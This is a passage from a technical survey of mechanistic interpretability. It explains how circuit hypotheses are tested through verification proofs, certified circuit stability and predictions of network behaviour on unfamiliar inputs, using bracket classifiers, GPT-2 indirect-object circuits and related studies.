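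In the network with 432 parameters, researchers found one neuron that approximately holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one, and others that hold similar maxima. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons to the handmade ones, and they had no account of how the neurons' approximation errors add up. So although their explanation was convincing and partly correct, it was not enough to produce a competitive estimate.

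As a test of explanations, the comparison with sampling is less vulnerable to canceling errors than loss recovery is. Two mistakes could offset each other in a single estimate and make it accurate by luck. ARC therefore adds noise to the weights to create many variants of the network, then averages the squared error of the estimates. Squared errors can't offset each other, so a lucky estimate on one network is unlikely to make the average error low.

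A second measure, surprise accounting, penalises under-specified hypotheses. It measures, in bits, how many unlikely facts must be checked for an explanation and how surprising the true accuracy remains afterwards. The explanation of the smallest network comes to about 40 bits, 22 of them for the two near-equalities. "It outputs the right answer" explains none of the accuracy, so all the surprise remains. Checking every region one by one would explain the accuracy, but the number of regions, and therefore of bits, grows exponentially with depth.

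A hypothesis with the wrong intermediate variables can still pass if they lead to the same estimates. The estimate also applies only to a stated distribution of inputs, so a hypothesis that holds only on that distribution can pass too.

### Proving something narrower

Researchers who want certainty must prove weaker claims. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proves that a circuit makes the same choices as a short symbolic program. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit agrees with the network it comes from. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound the difference between a layer and the simpler network used to interpret it.

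| What the proof compares | Inputs covered | Networks | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit and symbolic program | 1,280 listed prompts | A rebuilt model the size of GPT-2 small | 67 seconds for the final checks, after retraining |
| Circuit and full network | Every point in small regions around chosen inputs | Vision models | One verifier run for each candidate circuit |
| Layer and interpretable replacement | A continuous set of activations around a sentence's | GPT-2 and other open models | A series of verifier runs for each layer |

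These methods all limit how much errors can compound. Somani computes exact values for a finite list of prompts, Hadad and colleagues confine the inputs to small regions, and Ladner and Althoff stop after a single layer.

### A circuit checked against a program

Somani's main example is a circuit that closes quotation marks. Given a prompt with an opening mark, the circuit must produce a closing mark of the same kind, single or double. The proof compares the scores of only these two candidates, not the rest of the vocabulary.

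The circuit runs from the word embeddings through one MLP and one attention head to the output. On all 1,280 prompts, it makes the same choice as the reference program, and changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter don't affect the choice. Each of the circuit's three connections is also necessary in the weak sense that setting it to zero changes the choice on at least one prompt, and for each connection this happens on 640 prompts.

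The last property covers infinitely many cases. Suppose something changes every activation just before the output by at most $\varepsilon$. If $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the output weights of the right and the wrong mark, the worst change lowers the right mark's lead $m$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between those weights. The choice is therefore safe exactly when

$$m > \varepsilon\,\|u_y - u_t\|_1.$$

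This is also a worst-case argument, but it is exact, because only one linear step remains and a single change can cause all the harm at once. The tolerable change was at least 0.015 for every prompt, above the required 0.01.

These proofs apply to a model that Somani built for the purpose. It is the size of GPT-2 small but uses attention and activation functions that are easier to verify, and further training removed its normalisation layers. Somani then replaced the learned attention pattern in the circuit's head with a small program that uses only the tokens and their positions.

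Retraining could easily have undermined the result. In earlier tests on a model with about 8,000 parameters, ordinary retraining restored the right answers by bypassing the inserted program. Somani therefore retrained only the weights that read from and write for the program. With the program's contribution removed, the retrained model behaves exactly as it did before this retraining, so it can't have created a new bypass.

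The guarantee does not explain how the original GPT-2 closes quotation marks. That could be hard to explain, since the circuit for a related task, choosing between square and curly closing brackets, was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads.

Checking every prompt prevents differences on one prompt from cancelling out differences on another, but any program that makes the same choices would pass the comparison. Somani installed the attention step, so its method is known, but the MLP could still compute something other than what the explanation describes. The necessity test shows only that a connection matters, so the explanation could still have the wrong intermediate variable. Hypotheses that hold only on a particular distribution also pass, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts.

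### Circuits that agree with the network over a region

Hadad and colleagues use two definitions of a robust circuit. For input robustness, they hold everything outside the circuit constant and require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output across a region of inputs. For patching robustness, they keep the circuit's input fixed and let the omitted parts take any activations that some input in the region produces.

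Patching robustness is a milder version of pessimal ablation. It takes the worst case only over combinations that occur together on a real input, which avoids some of the impossible situations that weaken compact proofs. The explanation that names only the induction head therefore also passes this test if the omitted parts offset each other on every input.

To check a circuit against either definition, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. They then use a standard verifier to try to prove that the two outputs can't differ by more than $\delta$. Circuits found by sampling often failed this test, even for extremely small changes to the input.

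The researchers also want circuits without superfluous parts, but these parts can be hard to detect when components' outputs cancel. In one example, a network combines the outputs of six components by exclusive-or, and the result equals its second input, $x_2$. The first component outputs $x_2$, while the second and third both output $x_1$. A circuit made of these three components gives the right answer because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. The first component would be enough by itself, but each of the three looks necessary because removing any one of them breaks the circuit.

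Stronger tests of minimality need more verifier runs. For $N$ components, a binary search that finds at least one necessary component takes on the order of $\log N$ runs. Checking that every remaining component is individually necessary can take on the order of $N^2$ runs. For a thousand components, that is about ten runs for the first test and a million for the second. The second test would still accept the circuit with the two cancelling copies.

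Errors on different inputs can't cancel out to make a robust circuit look faithful, because the tolerance applies to each input separately. Within the region, the guarantee also doesn't depend on the input distribution. But it covers only a list of components, so two people could attribute different algorithms and intermediate variables to the same circuit, and the proof would support both equally.

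### A layer and its interpretable replacement

Many interpretations of language models rely on a second network that is easier to read. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from a short list of active features, and a transcoder does the same for the output of an MLP. Researchers label the features and treat them as a description of the model, which is reasonable only if the second network computes nearly the same thing as the original.

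For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of activations, Ladner and Althoff certify a bound of the form

$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h)\|_\infty \leq \delta,$$

where TC is the transcoder and the norm picks out the largest difference in any coordinate. For an autoencoder, they compare the activations with their reconstruction. They find the smallest provable $\delta$ by binary search, and search for damaging activations to see how large the difference really gets.

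The set is meant to cover every version of a sentence with some words replaced by synonyms. Current verifiers can't trace all these versions through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff instead collect activations from altered sentences at each layer and take every weighted average of them. The proof covers all these averages, including many that no sentence produces, but an untested sentence may produce activations outside the set.

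For GPT-2, the bound for the autoencoder at layer 1 was below 1, about as large as the changes that the altered sentences caused in the model itself. The bounds for later layers were much larger. The differences found by direct search also rose in those layers, so loose proofs can't be the only reason for the larger bounds.

Training the layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier's bound in its objective lowered the certified difference by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the sentence changed. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed for 21% of sentences when one word was replaced with a synonym.

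A small $\delta$ rules out a replacement that is accurate on average but far off for some activations in the set. It provides little evidence about mechanism. An autoencoder that copied its input would have a $\delta$ of zero and explain nothing, which is why the requirement of few active features matters. A transcoder can match an MLP's output through different steps, and the bound doesn't test whether its features are labeled correctly. The bounds for single layers also don't combine into a bound for the whole model. If every layer were replaced, the errors of each replacement would feed into the next, and the original problem would return.

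### Certifying that a circuit is stable

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify that the search for a circuit is stable, not that the circuit agrees with the network. A search usually starts from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and changing a few of them can change the circuit it finds. Their certificate guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that decisions about which components belong to the circuit stay the same after up to $r$ additions, removals or replacements in the set.

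The method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this many times. A component enters the certified circuit if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. If the search leaves it out that often, it stays out, and otherwise the method abstains. The permitted number of changes is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

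The formula holds because a random subset avoids $r$ particular examples with probability $p^r$, so changing those examples can shift a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that began with more than $\tau$ of the votes keeps its majority as long as $1 - p^r$ is no larger than $\tau - 0.5$. With a threshold of 95%, the guarantee covers up to five changed examples when 90% of examples are deleted, but none when only half are.

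The certificate works with any search algorithm and needs no formal verifier, but each run of the search can use only a small part of the data. The guarantee also doesn't show that the circuit is right. A search that always returned the same arbitrary neuron would be perfectly stable. If nearly all the crocodile photographs showed water, a neuron that detects water could stay in the circuit through any five changes. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out any of the four kinds of wrong hypothesis.

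Stability may still help in practice, because components that appear or disappear when a few examples change are often accidents of the dataset. In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues found that certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate and had up to 80% fewer components than ordinary ones. For the image classifiers, the improvement also held on different kinds of pictures from those used in the search. The certificate doesn't guarantee these results on other datasets.

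## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from the hypothesised algorithm

Every test so far takes its inputs from a set or a distribution that someone chose beforehand, so a hypothesis that holds only there can pass all of them. A direct way to expose such a hypothesis is to use it to predict what the network will do on inputs of another kind, then run the network. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as an algorithm that gives an answer for any input, including kinds of input that nobody has tested.
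2. Find a rival algorithm that gives the same answers on the test distribution.
3. Search for inputs on which the two algorithms give different answers.
4. Record the hypothesis's answer for each of these inputs.
5. Run the network and compare.

The hypothesised algorithm predicts the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. One rival explanation is always that the network simply does the task correctly, and a prediction can count against that explanation only if it is of a mistake the network then makes.

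### Two rules for brackets, and a third that nobody proposed

Suppose a network classifies strings of brackets, and the hypothesis is that it checks whether the string contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rival is that it checks whether the brackets are correctly nested. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$, the two rules are

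$$\text{equal counts: } o(n) = c(n), \qquad \text{nested: } o(n) = c(n) \text{ and } o(j) \geq c(j) \text{ for every } j.$$

The string )( has one bracket of each kind, so the first rule accepts it. Its first symbol is a closing bracket with no opening bracket before it, so the second rule rejects it.

Strings like )(, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested, are uncommon. Of all strings of 40 brackets, 12.5% have equal counts, and one in 21 of those is correctly nested. A rule that checks only for equal counts therefore agrees with one that checks nesting on 88% of random strings of this length, and on every string in a sample that contains none like )(.

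Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built this kind of sample in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* Half of their million training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. They trained 270 small transformers on these strings, varying the number of layers, the random seed and other settings. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts and incorrect nesting. One group accepted nearly all of these strings, as the counting rule does, and another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule does. The networks' answers on familiar strings could not have distinguished the two groups.

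A third, smaller group followed neither rule. On the new strings, these networks answered "yes" if the first symbol was an opening bracket and "no" otherwise. Two short strings are enough to separate all three rules:

| String | Equal counts | Correctly nested | First symbol opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| | yes | yes | yes |
| (() | no | no | yes |
| )( | yes | no | no |
|)( | yes | no | yes |

The first two rows show strings of a familiar kind, and the last two show new ones. A researcher who tested only )( and got "no" would conclude that the network checks nesting, although the first-symbol rule also gives "no".

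### Why more samples from the old distribution don't help

If two algorithms give the same answer on every input in a distribution, the network agrees with both equally often on that distribution. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the agreement rate but can't distinguish between the algorithms.

For example, the graph that checks whether 1/x0 < 1/x1 gives the same answers on the digits from 1 to 9 as a check of whether x0 > x1, so no run on those digits can refute the hypothesis that it checks whether x0 > x1. A single run with one positive and one negative number shows that the hypothesis does not hold for all numbers.

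### Simplified models that diverge on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it. They might keep only the few strongest patterns in its activations, assuming the rest doesn't matter. This assumption is easy to test because the simplified network is itself an algorithm that runs on any input.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran this test on two-layer transformers that predict closing brackets. The strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the network had to choose the right type at least ten positions after the corresponding opening bracket. The trained networks were always right on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, almost always right on unfamiliar patterns, and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

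The simplifications concerned the attention head in the second layer. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a list of numbers at the current position, the query, with a list at each earlier position, the key. Friedman and colleagues simplified the head in three ways:

- They kept only the strongest patterns in the keys and queries, which they found by singular value decomposition.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster.
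- They made the head put all its attention on the position with the best match.

With only four numbers left in each key and query, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100% of strings with familiar patterns. It differed considerably on unfamiliar patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. Simplifying the network by clustering had the same problem. A researcher who relied on either simplification would have expected the network to generalise worse than it does.

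The third simplification erred in the other direction. It matched the original network on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so it would have made the network look more reliable than it is. Because simplified models can err in either direction, no general correction, such as always expecting the real network to do worse, would fix their predictions.

The original network finds the matching bracket by tracking how deep each position is. The errors suggest that the simplified keys keep coarse information about depth, such as whether it is odd or even, but lose some finer distinctions. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even is often enough in short, shallow strings, where there are few brackets to attend to, but less often in complicated ones. The patterns that explain most of the variation on familiar data are therefore not always the ones the network needs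 on other data.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers that they trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the network kept its correct predictions. It kept more of them on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The effect was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code and they simplified a head that appears to be an induction head. In that case, 75% of the correct predictions stayed the same in Java, but as few as 61% did in one of the other languages.

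However, Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because other features of human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next.

### Prompts that break the indirect-object algorithm

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to derive a model's failures from a circuit. It studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, which involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The paper traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads and summarised what the heads do as an algorithm that finds all the names in the prompt (Mary, John, John), removes every name that occurs more than once, and outputs the remaining name.

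This algorithm should run into trouble if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, for instance that she had a good day. As a control, they used the same sentences about John. The lead in this table is the difference between the network's scores for the right and the wrong name:

| Prompts | Average lead of the right name | Share with the wrong name ahead |
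|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the possibility that any extra sentence would have caused the errors. But the result fits the algorithm only loosely. When both names occur twice, the algorithm removes both and has nothing left to output. Choosing between the names at random would then be right about half the time, but the network was right on three prompts out of four.

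A simpler hypothesis, that the network prefers whichever name occurs less often, explains the table equally well. Mary occurs once and John twice in the original prompts, the gap is larger in the control, and the two names occur equally often in the prompts that cause errors. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested prompts in which Mary occurs twice ("DoubleIO") or three times ("TripleIO"), while John still occurs twice. In TripleIO prompts John is the less frequent name, so the simpler rival predicts John, although the correct answer is Mary. The network still favoured Mary on average, which counts against the rival. This result also counts against the hypothesised algorithm, at least as Nainani and colleagues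 read it, because they expected the algorithm to remove the most repeated name.

They ran the circuit on the same prompts too, with everything outside it replaced by average activations:

| Prompts | Network's lead | Circuit's lead | Circuit divided by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

A lead of 2.12 corresponds to an 89% probability for Mary over John. So the algorithm predicted failure, the isolated circuit was almost always right, and the network was somewhere in between. The written algorithm and the isolated circuit were supposed to describe the same mechanism, and tests on the original prompts had revealed no difference between them.

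Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's surprising success to the ablation. Some heads in the circuit detect repeated names, and others steer attention away from them. In the original prompts only John is repeated, so the circuit includes a connection from John's second mention to the detecting heads but not those from other words. In the new prompts Mary is repeated too, but the isolated circuit can't detect this, so it suppresses John every time and gets the right answer. In the full network, several of these heads divide their attention about equally between the two repeated names.

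Restoring the missing connections, ten for each extra mention of Mary, made the circuit behave more like the network. The 26 heads and 110 original connections stayed the same. The circuit's lead fell to 1.62 for DoubleIO and 0.97 for TripleIO, which is 77% and 78% of the network's own lead. The network also does better when Mary comes first, but the three-step algorithm doesn't take the order of the names into account.

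The original distribution can also contain inputs on which a circuit and the network behave differently. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on fewer than 1% of the original prompts, so the rival hypothesis that it always picks the right name predicts its answer more than 99% of the time. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore scored circuits separately on the prompts the network gets right and those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, four circuits for this task, including the one from 2022, gave the network's answer on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right but only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The 2022 circuit preserved 96% of the right name's average lead over the wrong one but reproduced only 15% of the network's errors.

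Errors tend to occur where the lead is small, so a slight inaccuracy in the circuit could flip them. This cannot fully explain the gap, because a gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers that had equally small leads. They also restored 63 omitted components to the circuit, each an attention head at a particular position. On new prompts, the restored circuit reproduced 75% of the errors, up from 14%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. The gap was absent for one circuit on a task about completing Python documentation, which reproduced 69% of the errors and 66% of the correct answers.

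### Failures predicted from a bracket circuit

The clearest recent example comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. One of its networks has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. The circuit for this task works in three steps:

1. A detector responds to each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the detector's value over all the text so far, and the network treats this average as the nesting depth.
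3. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the network writes two closing brackets if the average is above it.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the network gets both right. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the flat list raises the average to about 0.2, so the network should wrongly write two closing brackets. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens but still has two opening brackets, the average falls to 0.1, so the network should wrongly write only one closing bracket.

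The researchers tried both changes and got both errors. The failure on long lists occurred in the full network and varied with the strength of the activation that holds the average.

Each of these errors has other possible explanations, but together they exclude more of them:

| Hypothesis | Flat list after a stray bracket | Very long nested list |
|---|---|---|
| The network tracks nesting correctly | One bracket | Two brackets |
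| It counts opening brackets | Two brackets | Two brackets |
| It averages over opening brackets | Two brackets | One bracket |
| Observed | Two brackets | One bracket |

The failure on long lists also appeared in ordinary, dense transformers of similar ability, which makes it weaker evidence for the circuit. Transformers of this size may lose track of brackets in long texts for several reasons, in which case the long-list error would have been likely even if the proposed algorithm were wrong. The link between the error and one particular activation is better evidence that averaging causes it in the sparse network. The paper gives an example of the stray-bracket error but no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably that prediction holds.

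### What a failed prediction refutes

A wrong prediction shows that the network does not follow the hypothesised algorithm on that input. The network might still follow the algorithm on the original distribution, in which case the hypothesis was wrong only about which inputs the algorithm applies to.

The first-symbol networks are a real case of this. On familiar strings, the first-symbol rule would be 75% accurate, because it accepts every balanced string but also half of the unbalanced ones. The networks were at least 99% accurate on these strings, so they must have used something better. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A researcher who had found a counting mechanism in such a network would have wrongly predicted "yes" for )(, even if the mechanism was real.

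Language models may also switch mechanisms. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost no overlap. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B reproduced 93% of the model's performance when the question concerned the first item in a prompt, but only 27% when it concerned the eighth. The same study found no such breakdown for arithmetic, so changing the wording does not always change the mechanism.

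Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) divided inputs into frequency bands and obtained a structurally different circuit for each. The circuits still worked on each other's inputs, and interchange interventions showed that their internal representations were interchangeable. Similarly, the indirect-object circuit kept all its heads on the new prompts and needed only extra connections, so the failed prediction mostly refuted the claim about which words feed the heads.

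These possibilities could prevent the test from refuting any hypothesis, because every failure can be blamed on a change of mechanism. Stating the hypothesis's scope before running the network avoids this problem. The hypothesis then has the form "for every input in $S$, the network computes its answer by algorithm $A$", and a wrong prediction refutes it only if the input is in $S$.

The description of $S$ must let people check whether an input belongs to $S$ without running the network, as "all strings of up to 40 brackets" and "prompts with two names, exactly one of which is repeated" do. "Inputs on which the network uses this mechanism" is unsuitable because it excludes every failure by definition.

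The stated scope also determines which successes count as evidence. If a researcher would dismiss a failure on some input as out of scope, a success on the same input doesn't support the hypothesis. For example, the narrow description of the indirect-object prompts excludes prompts with two repeated names, so neither errors nor successes on those prompts are evidence about the three-step algorithm.

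Limiting a claim to the prompts already tested protects it from being refuted by new ones, but makes it less useful because it then predicts nothing. But a wide scope can be unfair to a hypothesis, because inputs that are new to the hypothesis may also be new to the network. GPT-2 small's training data very probably included many passages in which two people are each mentioned twice, so an account of the task should cover its behaviour on them. The training data for the bracket networks contained no strings like )(, and nothing in it determined how the networks should treat them.

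When a prediction fails on new inputs within the hypothesis's stated scope, the researcher can locate the error by running interchange interventions on those inputs to check whether the activations still hold the quantities the hypothesis assigns to them. If they do, the hypothesis probably identifies the right parts but is wrong about how they combine. If they don't, the network is likely to be using other parts.

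### What a correct prediction supports

How much a correct prediction supports a hypothesis depends on how likely the same result was under the rivals. For a hypothesis $H$, a rival $R$ and a result $E$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)}.$$

Suppose a network follows whichever rule it has learned 99% of the time, and it rejects `)(`. This result is 99 times as likely if the rule is correct nesting as if it is equal counts, so the odds shift by a factor of 99 towards correct nesting. The odds between correct nesting and the first-symbol rule don't change, because both rules reject any string that starts with a closing bracket. Testing a thousand more such strings wouldn't change those odds either, but if the network rejected `())(`, they would shift towards correct nesting, because the first-symbol rule accepts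 that string.

The number of correct predictions is a poor measure of how strongly they support the hypothesised algorithm, because a serious rival may make the same predictions. If there are two possible answers, a network that answers at random matches ten predictions in a row with a probability of one in 1,024. Ten matches are therefore strong evidence against random answering, but few people would have proposed that explanation.

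This is also why predicted errors are stronger evidence for a hypothesised mechanism than predicted successes. A network that does its task well will usually answer correctly on slightly unfamiliar inputs, whatever its mechanism. The sparse network's two bracket errors, however, were unlikely unless something was wrong with how it measured depth.

A hypothesis can correctly predict a network's output on every possible input and still be wrong about the algorithm. For example, the hypothesis that a network runs quicksort would correctly predict every output of one that actually runs mergesort. Similarly, predicting outputs could not have revealed that the counting heads in the 2022 bracket classifier also depend on the first bracket. Any string that starts with a closing bracket is unbalanced, so the original and corrected hypotheses give the same final answer for every string.

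The same limitation applies to attention patterns. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that certain two-layer transformers can predict brackets optimally at any length with many different attention patterns. Some attend to the last unmatched brackets, as a programmer might expect, while another attends to all positions equally. Correct answers on longer strings would therefore not show which pattern a network uses.

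Predictions are a stricter test when they cover the network's internals as well as its outputs. In the sparse network, the averaging hypothesis implied both that the answer would change as the list grew and that one activation would weaken. A rival hypothesis that implied the same outputs but a different method would not have implied the weaker activation.

### A few runs, and a lot of thought

Testing each prediction takes one ordinary run of the network, while a precise estimate of interchange intervention accuracy takes thousands of paired runs. Searching for inputs on which candidate algorithms disagree doesn't require the network. A laptop can compare several bracket rules on all 2,046 strings of up to ten brackets almost instantly.

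Writing the algorithm takes much longer. Each sparse circuit took roughly a researcher-day, and the researchers had chosen three that looked simple, in networks trained to be easy to read. The algorithm also has to be complete enough to run. For example, "Remove all repeated names and output the one that is left" gives no answer when no name is left, so two people could fill this gap differently and record opposite predictions.

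Using an isolated circuit or a simplified network as the algorithm avoids this work, since both run on any input. But their predictions also depend on the ablation or the simplification. For example, the indirect-object circuit outperformed the network it was meant to explain.

Rival algorithms are the hardest part to supply, because no procedure lists all the algorithms that fit a set of data. Li and colleagues found the first-symbol rule only because they trained hundreds of networks and grouped them by their answers on the new strings. They also forecast a network's rule from its attention patterns, without first writing down an algorithm for how it works. Training hundreds of networks is feasible when each takes minutes, but far too expensive for a large language model. In early 2025, the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* still listed as open questions how to judge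 hypotheses by how well they predict behaviour and which stress tests would reliably expose a misleading hypothesis.

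## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from observed internals

For most language model behaviour, researchers have no algorithm complete enough to make predictions. An easier approach is to measure something inside the network on familiar inputs, such as which tokens an attention head attends to, and use it to predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones. This requires only a reliable association between the measurement and the behaviour. Two studies from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether the measured feature must also cause the behaviour.

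### Attention patterns as signs of a bracket rule

Li and colleagues wanted to predict whether each of their 270 bracket classifiers would follow the counting rule or the nesting rule on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. They wanted to base each prediction only on that classifier's attention patterns on familiar strings.

They looked at the attention from the end-of-string marker, where the network gives its answer. They call a position a violation if the string up to that point contains more closing than opening brackets. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other positions, whichever group gets more. They call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

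Nearly all these heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends on a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other positions.

| String | Opening minus closing brackets so far | Violation-detecting head attends to | Sign-matching head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Positions 3 and 4 | Positions 3 and 4 |
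| `)(((` | −1, 0, 1, 2 | Position 1 | Positions 2, 3 and 4 |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | Position 3 | Positions 1, 2 and 4 |

The first two strings are a familiar kind, and the third is new. Among networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, and 8% had both.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The forecasting rule is that a network with at least one hierarchical head will check nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had such a head, so the absence of one is weaker evidence about a network's behaviour than its presence.

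Li and colleagues also report the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On networks held out at random, the head rule scored 0.85, but a predictor that used only each network's number of layers, number of heads and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) scored 0.95. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule and never had hierarchical heads, so a third of the networks were easy to classify.

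A harder test compares networks with the same depth and weight decay. The head rule scored 0.73 on it and the training settings 0.54. The settings had little room to do better because only the number of heads still varied. But the 0.73 shows that attention patterns contain information about the rule that the training settings don't.

Li and colleagues did slightly better still with a classifier trained on five attention statistics that make no reference to nesting, including the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. It scored 0.88 on the random split and 0.75 on the harder test. The head rule's success is therefore weak evidence that the forecast works because it is based on tracking violations.

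Their second task was to turn statements into questions. They analysed 79 language models of about 19 million parameters each. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb always belonged to the main clause, so a model could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The new sentences were like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

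The predictor was a head in the first three layers that put over 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule, and these made up 85% of all the models that followed it. It follows that about 8 of the 20 models without the head, or 40%, also followed the rule. The head's presence helps predict a model's behaviour, but not reliably enough to judge a single model.

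### A pattern that works against the rule it predicts

To test whether hierarchical heads help to implement the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket networks attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected a smaller share of badly nested strings, as expected if these heads support the rule, but networks with sign-matching heads rejected a larger share. The directions were the same when the researchers made attention uniform in one head at a time, or replaced each attention pattern with its average over the new strings. Sign-matching attention therefore makes networks worse at checking nesting, even though it occurs mostly in networks that do check it.

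The table suggests a possible reason. Every new string has equal counts, so it never ends on a violation, and a sign-matching head attends away from the positions that show the string is badly nested. Li and colleagues conjecture that these heads are by-products of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay tends to remove leftovers but made these heads more common.

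One weakness of this experiment is that the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings, whereas the forecast uses their behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on the new ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, flattening attention tended to make networks of both types worse at nesting. So a pattern can suppress a rule that it correlates with, but the experiment doesn't show this for patterns measured on familiar strings, which the forecast relies on.

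Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). An ablation on familiar data alone would have missed most of what these heads do on new data. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed the results by less than one percentage point, but other parts of the model may compensate for their loss, so this doesn't prove that the heads have no role. Li and colleagues therefore present the suppression in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist and don't claim that they are common.

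### Predicting errors from a causal variable

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a given prompt correctly. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate the variables of a hypothesised algorithm in the model, using familiar prompts that it answered correctly. They assumed that if the model usually gets its answers by computing a certain variable, an answer it reaches without that variable is more likely to be wrong.

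Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests this with interchange interventions. In the indirect-object task, for example, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence:

1. Run the model on a new prompt. Suppose the expected answer is the first name, so the variable should have the value "first".
2. Take the activations that DAS identified as holding the variable, and copy them into runs on $k$ familiar prompts with other names.
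3. Count how often the model now answers with the first name in the familiar prompt.
4. The higher this share, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

In the notation used for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the score of a new prompt $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\Big[\kappa\big(\text{Int}(L, b_i, x, \Pi(V))\big) = H(b_i;\, V = v)\Big],$$

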